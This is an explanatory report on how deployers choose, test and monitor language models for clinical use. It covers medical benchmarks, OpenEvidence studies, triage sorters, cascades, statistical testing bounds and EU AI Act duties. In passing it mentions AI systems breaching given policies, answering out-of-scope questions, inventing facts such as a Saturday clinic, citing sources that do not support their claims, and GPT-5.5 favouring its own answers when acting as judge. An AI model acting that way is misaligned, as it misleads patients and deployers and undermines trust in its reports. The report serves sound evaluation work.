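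Even the questions about explicit rules tested whether the model remembered a guideline, not whether it would follow a protocol it was given. The clinic would put its own protocol in the system prompt, perhaps with local rules that differ from national ones. A model that knows the national guideline well might follow it even when the clinic's protocol requires something else. The pre-consultation study by Seo and colleagues came closer to the clinic's situation, since its models had to question patients according to diagnostic guidelines.

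*Medmarks* contains some direct evidence on instruction following, though without figures. In early trials, Warner and colleagues noticed that models sometimes chose the right answer but lost the mark because they ignored the required format. Small models and medically trained ones did this more often, although GPT-5.1 also sometimes wrote a paragraph when told to be concise. The researchers then changed the scoring program to accept answers in several forms.

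That change was reasonable for a test of medical knowledge, but the gains from medical training reported in *Medmarks* therefore don't account for failures that would stop a clinic's booking software. This also fits the experiments on narrow training described earlier, in which models gained subject knowledge but became worse at following instructions. A clinic considering a medical model would need to run its own format checks, because a high score on a medical benchmark may reflect lenient scoring.

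Small models were also less consistent in *Medmarks*. Their scores changed more when the researchers shuffled the answer options, which shouldn't matter to someone who knows the answer. Shuffling affected frontier models too. Grok 4's score on one small dataset varied by 0.11 when the order changed, but by only 0.02 when it stayed the same.

### What document search adds

Clinical products usually have access to documents, so comparing one with a model that lacks such access exaggerates the value of medical training. *LiveMedBench* gives a rough idea of how much search can contribute. Yan and colleagues tested six models on cases from January 2026, with and without passages retrieved from medical sources.

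| Model | Score without search (%) | Score with search (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36.84 | 37.17 | 0.33 |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 24.54 | 25.21 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 24.21 | 27.39 | 3.18 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23.24 | 24.18 | 0.94 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.19 | 20.45 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.68 | 15.47 | 6.79 |

Search helped every model, and helped the smallest one most. Qwen3-14B's score nearly doubled with search, but was still less than half of GPT-5.2's score without it. Search also reversed one comparison between a medical and a general model. Baichuan-M3 was slightly ahead of Grok 4.1 without search and about two points behind with it.

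Kim and colleagues found that search could reduce hallucinations, but helped less when a model was poor at reconciling the retrieved text with what it had already learned. This gives some support to FICO's warning about retrieval, although the problem is limited to particular models and is not a reason to avoid search altogether.

Zhao and colleagues did not give the general models a document search, so we cannot tell from their results how much of OpenEvidence's performance comes from its access to literature. In the physician study described next, the general models had web search.

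### Two opposite verdicts on OpenEvidence

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, in which general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Later that month, physicians in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) preferred OpenEvidence to three general models. The table compares the parts of the studies that used doctors' real questions.

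| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical products | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Questions | 100, from an organisation's ChatGPT service | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 US states, matched to questions by specialty |
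| Method | Score each answer separately on a four-point scale | Compare two answers |
| Did raters know which system wrote an answer? | No | No |
| Preferred systems | General models | OpenEvidence |

Each study took its questions from users of one of the systems it tested, which could bias the results. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for a simple lookup, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If other doctors do the same, OpenEvidence and ChatGPT each receive more of the questions they answer well.

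Feng and colleagues' published questions fit this pattern. One is about the size that distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a mass, and another is about how soon after delivery to recheck a blood sugar measure. The researchers also excluded follow-up questions and requests for summaries, translations or documentation. Many hospitals would want an assistant to handle those tasks, and a general model might have done better on them.

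Feng and colleagues measured preferences with a win difference:

win difference = 100 × (wins − losses) / all comparisons

Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0 per cent of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7 per cent, and no different in the rest, a win difference (wins minus losses) of about 30 points. When physicians saw only the text of the answers, OpenEvidence's average win difference for accuracy against its three rivals was 24.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1.

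OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was in source quality. The general models also had web search, so access to documents alone cannot explain the lead. OpenEvidence may find better documents, or present them in a way that doctors prefer. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little clinical prompting and acknowledge that better prompts might have improved the answers. The comparison therefore shows what a doctor gets from each tool with little effort, and a hospital that wrote a careful system prompt could get a different result.

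Part of GPT-5.5's poor result may also reflect a preference for fuller answers. It gave the shorter answer in 83.4 per cent of its comparisons, and in those its win difference for accuracy was −23.2. When its answer was longer, the win difference was 2.1. OpenEvidence had a positive score whether its answer was longer or shorter.

The source of the questions cannot explain the whole disagreement, because both studies also used HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI developed. In the NYU study, GPT scored 88.0 per cent on HealthBench and OpenEvidence scored 62.6 per cent, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. In the other study, physicians comparing answers to HealthBench questions preferred OpenEvidence, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy.

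One possible reason is that AI models graded the HealthBench answers in the NYU study. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when judging. But the AI judges in their study generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so AI grading alone does not fully explain it either. The studies also used different versions of the systems and different scoring methods, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

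The NYU researchers also tested the systems on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. EMARKETER reports that Gemini scored 97.4 per cent and OpenEvidence 89.6. Spichak reports that peer reviewers worried that general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training. The researchers added the 100 real questions in response, and two outside experts told Spichak that those questions were the most convincing part of the study.

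Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the NYU researchers of hiding that they were building a competing product. The company says it had refused their request for access to its system for that product. Oermann stands by the results and says the researchers disclosed their interests as the rules required.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the second study, emailed the survey and paid the physicians who took part. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, planned the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. These precautions make bias in the analysis less likely, but cannot correct for the choice of questions or for who replied. Only 149 of the 12,000 invited physicians completed the survey. Respondents without an OpenEvidence account also preferred the product, but by a smaller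 margin.

Neither study provides a hallucination rate that deployers can rely on. Physicians judged which of two answers was more accurate, but both answers could still contain mistakes. The physicians also often disagreed. Two physicians who compared the same answers agreed only about three-quarters of the time, even when ratings one step apart on a five-point scale counted as agreement.

Neither study tested whether the systems obey a hospital's own rules. A product that answers doctors' questions very well could still ignore an instruction to recommend only drugs the hospital stocks. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

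The ranking is also likely to change with each release. In September 2026, Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model had scored 100 per cent on MedQA. This makes the product's 89.6 per cent in the NYU study out of date. It also means MedQA can barely distinguish the best systems, since general models were already close to the maximum.

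### Legal research products

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) measured hallucination more directly, in legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that combine a language model with a search of legal documents. The tools hallucinated in between 17 and 33 per cent of their answers, although some legal vendors had promised citations free of hallucination. GPT-4 did worse, but it had no legal database to search, so the comparison does not show that legal training reduced hallucination. These systems are now old, and the rates may not apply to current ones.

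The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The second kind of error is easy to miss because the case exists and the link works, so someone has to read the case to find it. The equivalent error in medical coding is a real SNOMED code with the wrong meaning.

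## Choosing and testing a model for high-stakes use

Some errors can be found only by reading the cited case, which makes testing slow. A deployer choosing a model for high-stakes work therefore has to consider how to find the model's mistakes as well as how often it makes them.

### What decides the choice

The form of the output matters most. If the job only needs answers from a fixed list, the deployer can rule out medical advice and other unwanted text with a model of any size. The model then only has to pick the right answer, the kind of task on which fine-tuned small models have done best. If the job needs free text, the deployer depends on the model's ability to follow instructions, and larger models are generally better at that.

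The deployer should then consider how often the rules change. If they change often, it is better to keep them in a prompt and use a model large enough to follow it. A larger model is also better for varied inputs, since small tuned models may do worse than larger ones on requests unlike their training examples.

A system needs more protection when an out-of-scope answer could do more harm. Even the best models tested in *OffTopicEval* answered some questions they should have declined, so a deployer needs a safeguard outside the model if such an answer could cause serious harm.

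Somebody also has to label examples, run the training and judge the results each time something changes. A hospital with nobody to do this could not correct its specialised model.

### Sorting referral letters

Suppose a hospital wants software to put each referral letter from a family doctor into one of 16 categories. The categories rarely change, and the letters resemble one another.

*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* (Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five general systems sorted 3,831 real referrals to a Portuguese eye department into categories. On average, the systems chose the right category 68.7 per cent of the time, and 73.4 per cent when the prompt included 957 labelled examples. ChatGPT 5.1 did best, averaging 78.0 per cent with the examples. Each system sorted all the referrals three times. On average,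 a system gave the same category all three times for 66.4 per cent of referrals without the examples and 77.0 per cent with them.

The set-up probably lowered these scores, because the researchers put thousands of referrals into a single prompt through each system's ordinary user interface, whereas a hospital would send them one at a time. But they also left out referrals that could not be reliably categorised, which made the task easier. Accuracy was consistently low in some rare categories, including acute visual loss, which can be an emergency. Good average accuracy could therefore hide one of the most serious errors.

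Fine-tuned small models have done better than prompted general ones on a related task. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) trained eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,250 emergency cases. The models assigned each patient a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Llama 3.2 1B chose the right level 29.4 per cent of the time before training and 65.3 per cent after. Tuned models beat Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only a prompt, and identified some of the most urgent patients that the Claude models missed. However, a program that always answered "2" would have been right about 46 per cent of the time, because almost all the patients were at level 2 or 3.

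The tuned models also beat the Claude models at recommending a specialist, but this result is weaker evidence. The hospital records did not say which specialist each patient needed, so Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to infer the reference answers from the final diagnoses. The test therefore measured agreement with Claude's answers, and doctors might not have agreed with those.

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, 2026) found that fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models made fewer serious errors in children's triage than GPT-4o, which was by then an old model. As in the comparison with Claude, the models differed in both size and specialisation.

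The hospital should treat urgency and specialty as separate decisions. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* evaluated seven general models on the records of 39,375 patients. Some were consistent in choosing a clinic or deciding on admission, but the models struggled to judge severity, and none was suitable for triage without supervision.

For this job, a fine-tuned small model is the better choice if the hospital has a few thousand labelled letters (the Portuguese hospital had 4,788). The software should restrict the output to the 16 categories plus "unsure", and staff should read letters marked "unsure" and any that mention sudden symptoms. A hospital with fewer labelled letters could start with a general model restricted to the same list, because Gondara and colleagues found that tuned small models can lose their advantage when training data is scarce. Staff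 corrections would then provide data for training a small model. Before choosing a small model, the hospital should fine-tune a larger one on the same letters to see how much accuracy it would lose with the small one.

### Passing on the hard cases

In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes a case to a larger model when its confidence is low. Sharma and Mehta recommend this arrangement for most agents.

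A cascade works only if low confidence is a good sign of error. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested cascades on 2,100 decisions about whether school pupils had explained their mathematics correctly. Three small commercial models made each judgement and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.857 and GPT-5.4 nano 0.757. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.678 because it used only three confidence values, nearly all of them close to 100. No confidence threshold could bring its cascade up to the accuracy of the larger Gemini model.

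The best cascade passed Haiku's less confident decisions to Claude Opus 4.6. Its agreement with human experts was 0.802 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.819 for Opus alone. The cascade cost 76 per cent less than Opus alone and took 61 per cent less time. But Haiku alone scored 0.783, so the cascade made up only about half of the difference between the two models. Burleigh simulated the cascades by trying every threshold on decisions both models had made. A hospital should check its chosen threshold on new cases, especially as fine-tuning may change how well a model's confidence predicts its errors.

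In clinical text, the choice of confidence measure makes a large difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared several on a set of medical cases. The AUROC was 0.760 for the model's own probabilities, 0.584 for a measure of its consistency, which is only slightly better than chance, and 0.923 for the paper's own method. That method has the model write descriptions of each possible diagnosis and then compares them with the patient's case, which takes much more computation than reading off a probability.

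Another approach is to sample several answers from the small model and escalate to a larger one if they disagree in meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) found that this worked well on school maths problems. Disagreement predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, and the combined system was up to nine percentage points more accurate than one that escalated the same number of questions at random. Disagreement also predicted errors on artificial arithmetic problems, but counting the digits and operations in the question predicted them just as well, so the repeated answers added nothing. On a set of factual questions, escalation was little use because the larger model often lacked the facts too.

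Sampling can also cost more than it saves. If the small model answers k times, a share r of cases go to the large model, and one large-model answer costs γ times as much as a small-model one, the cascade is cheaper than using the large model for everything only when

k + rγ < γ, or γ > k / (1 − r)

If a system samples the small model ten times per case and escalates 30 per cent of cases to the large model, it saves money over using the large model for every case only when the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer. If the system estimates confidence from a single answer instead, the large model needs to cost only about 1.4 times as much.

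The hospital could send uncertain letters to staff instead of to a larger model. However, Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, describes human triage of such referrals as only moderately accurate and reproducible, so a second person should independently review some of the difficult letters.

How many messages staff need to review also depends on the category. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) suggests that hospitals could eventually accept a self-care label automatically when two models agree on it, subject to audits. Agreement was less reliable for messages that needed urgent review, and the test contained too few emergencies to trust agreement on those.

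In any of these designs, a letter that the small model confidently puts in the wrong category goes through without a further check. Staff who read only the uncertain letters would never learn how often this happens, so the hospital should also have them check a random sample of the letters the model accepted.

### An assistant whose policies change every month

For a patient-facing assistant, a general model with the clinic's policies in its system prompt is the better choice. The assistant writes free text, members of the public can ask it anything, and in this example the clinic revises its policies every month. The clinic would have to repeat any fine-tuning each time, and narrow training could weaken the model's ability to follow the rules still in the prompt.

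However, a prompt alone is not enough, as the frontier agent's policy breaches in *AgentPolicyForge* showed. The clinic should enforce as many rules as possible in ordinary software. The booking system can reject any change that lacks a date of birth, and the chat window can always display the emergency number. When the clinic stops offering telephone appointments, it can remove them from the database so that the assistant cannot book one. Enforcing rules in software also shortens the prompt, which should help the model follow the rest.

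A small specialised model can still do part of this job. The rule about chest pain is unlikely to change from month to month, so the clinic could train a classifier to recognise possible emergencies and alert staff, whatever the assistant replies.

The clinic could also put a small scope filter in front of the general model. Suppose the filter declined 81 per cent of off-topic messages, like the small model that Sreedhar and colleagues trained to stay on topic, and the general model declined 95 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, only about 1 per cent of off-topic messages would get an answer (0.19 × 0.05). In practice, the filter is more likely to miss a message that the general model would also answer. At worst, it would miss all such messages, and the figure would stay at 5 per cent.

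The filter would also make mistakes. If it blocked 0.5 per cent of valid messages, it would turn away about 48 of 9,500 patients, in addition to any that the general model wrongly refused. It would not catch false answers to valid questions, such as an invented Saturday clinic. The clinic needs to test the filter and the assistant together, because separate tests would not show how much their errors overlap.

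If patients' messages have to stay on the clinic's own servers, the clinic could run an open general model of around 30 billion parameters. The clinic would need more expensive hardware than for a small model, but it could still change a rule by editing the prompt.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose the clinic wants to claim that its assistant gives drug advice in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

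(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test with no failures in 3,000 trials therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If any failures occur, the clinic needs more trials to support the same claim.

| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
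|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The clinic should fix the number of trials in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good makes the bound too low. It should also expect good models to fail the test sometimes. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰). A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject such a model.

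The bound applies only to messages like those in the test. If 1 per cent of 3,000 test messages mention chest pain, there are only 30 of them, and a perfect result on those leaves an upper bound of nearly 10 per cent on the failure rate. The study of online patient inquiries had 26 emergency cases, so even a model that caught them all could be missing up to 11 per cent of emergencies. The clinic has to collect extra examples of rare but dangerous situations and report those results separately. It also has to run a separate test of deliberate attempts to mislead the assistant, since people who make them can keep trying until one works.

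Sending the same 300 messages ten times does not count as 3,000 independent trials. Dong and colleagues found that failures cluster in particular requests, so repeats mostly retest requests that a model tends to handle consistently well or consistently badly.

Checking the answers is often the most time-consuming part of testing. At two minutes each, 3,000 replies would take a member of staff 100 hours. A program is faster but can miss failures. In an early version of Paramkusham's study, an unusual apostrophe distorted the refusal scores. If a checker detects only half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.2 per cent on the failure rate, so the clinic should measure the checker's own errors first.

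The hospital's sorter, which is perhaps 70 or 80 per cent accurate, cannot meet a limit of 0.1 per cent on all errors, and specialists may disagree about the correct category. The hospital could instead set a strict limit for a narrower failure that doctors can agree on, such as putting a letter about sudden loss of sight in a routine queue.

### When the model changes

The 3,000 trials are evidence about only one version of the system. Retraining changes weights that the model uses for every input, so it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. In Paramkusham's repeated training runs, refusals of harmful requests varied widely, yet losses on held-out examples from the subject were almost identical in most cases. A deployer who checked only the loss would have missed the difference in refusals.

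A vendor's update to a hosted model has the same effect, and the deployer may not know what changed. Editing the prompt also creates a new version to test. This is another reason for the clinic whose policies change monthly to put rules in software, where it can check them exactly. If it tests each changed rule on 300 new conversations and finds no failures, it can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent for that rule. That limit may be too high for drug advice but acceptable for parking information.

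When a model chooses from a fixed list of outputs, the deployer can label fewer examples by first comparing its outputs with the old model's. Suppose the hospital runs its old and new sorters on 3,000 recent letters. If they agree on every letter, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.1 per cent of such letters, and therefore that the new sorter's error rate is at most about 0.1 percentage points higher than the old one's. If they disagree on 40 letters, staff need to read only those 40 to see which sorter did better on this sample. This comparison rarely works for free text, because two good answers may share few words.

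Sharma and Mehta recommend running a new version on a copy of live traffic before release, then automatically restoring the old version if the share of outputs in a valid format falls by more than two percentage points. This check would catch a broken format, but not an increase in dangerous answers from 0.1 to 1 per cent. They also suggest updating the added LoRA weights every week using recent failures. A high-stakes deployer that did so would need to repeat its safety testing every week.

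A hospital that stores a model's weights on its own servers can decide when to change them, so it can keep using the version it tested and gather more evidence about that version with each letter it audits. This is true of large open models as well as small ones. With a hosted model, the hospital may be able to request a fixed version, but only until the vendor withdraws it.

In return, the hospital has to maintain the hardware, fix security problems and keep staff who understand the system. Sharma and Mehta also advise keeping the same versions of the software that runs the model, and a hospital that has to update this software should test again. Fixed weights can also become out of date. If family doctors start using a new referral form, the old tests no longer represent the letters the sorter receives.

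Falling prices weaken the argument for choosing a small model to save money. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. If a hospital spends £10,000 a year on a large model, a cascade that costs 76 per cent less saves £7,600. After a 13-fold fall in prices, it would save less than £600, which would barely cover the cascade's upkeep.

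Roodman and Bye used benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and warn that their figures are not exact. Deployers also get most of these savings by switching to newer models, and they have to repeat the safety tests each time they switch. Those tests may eventually cost more than running the model.

### Who is responsible for mistakes

A deployer remains responsible for its model's output. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, even after travelling. Another page on the website excluded applications after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

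In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for the passenger. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

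The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. But the legal test was whether the company had taken reasonable care, so records of testing could help a deployer defend itself. The error also concerned a written policy, and the clinic's assistant should take facts of that kind from an approved, current page.

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers, who develop AI systems or put them into service under their own name, and deployers, who use them. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A hospital that fine-tuned a general model for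 emergency triage would probably become a provider, with heavier duties, including risk management and technical documentation.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices. The referral sorter could fall under either date or neither, depending on its exact purpose. An assistant that only books appointments is less likely to count as high-risk, but people must still be told that they are dealing with an AI system. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

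If a high-risk system is already in use when the new rules start, the Act will generally apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital that keeps its sorter unchanged may therefore avoid duties that a major redesign would trigger, but it would need legal advice on whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.
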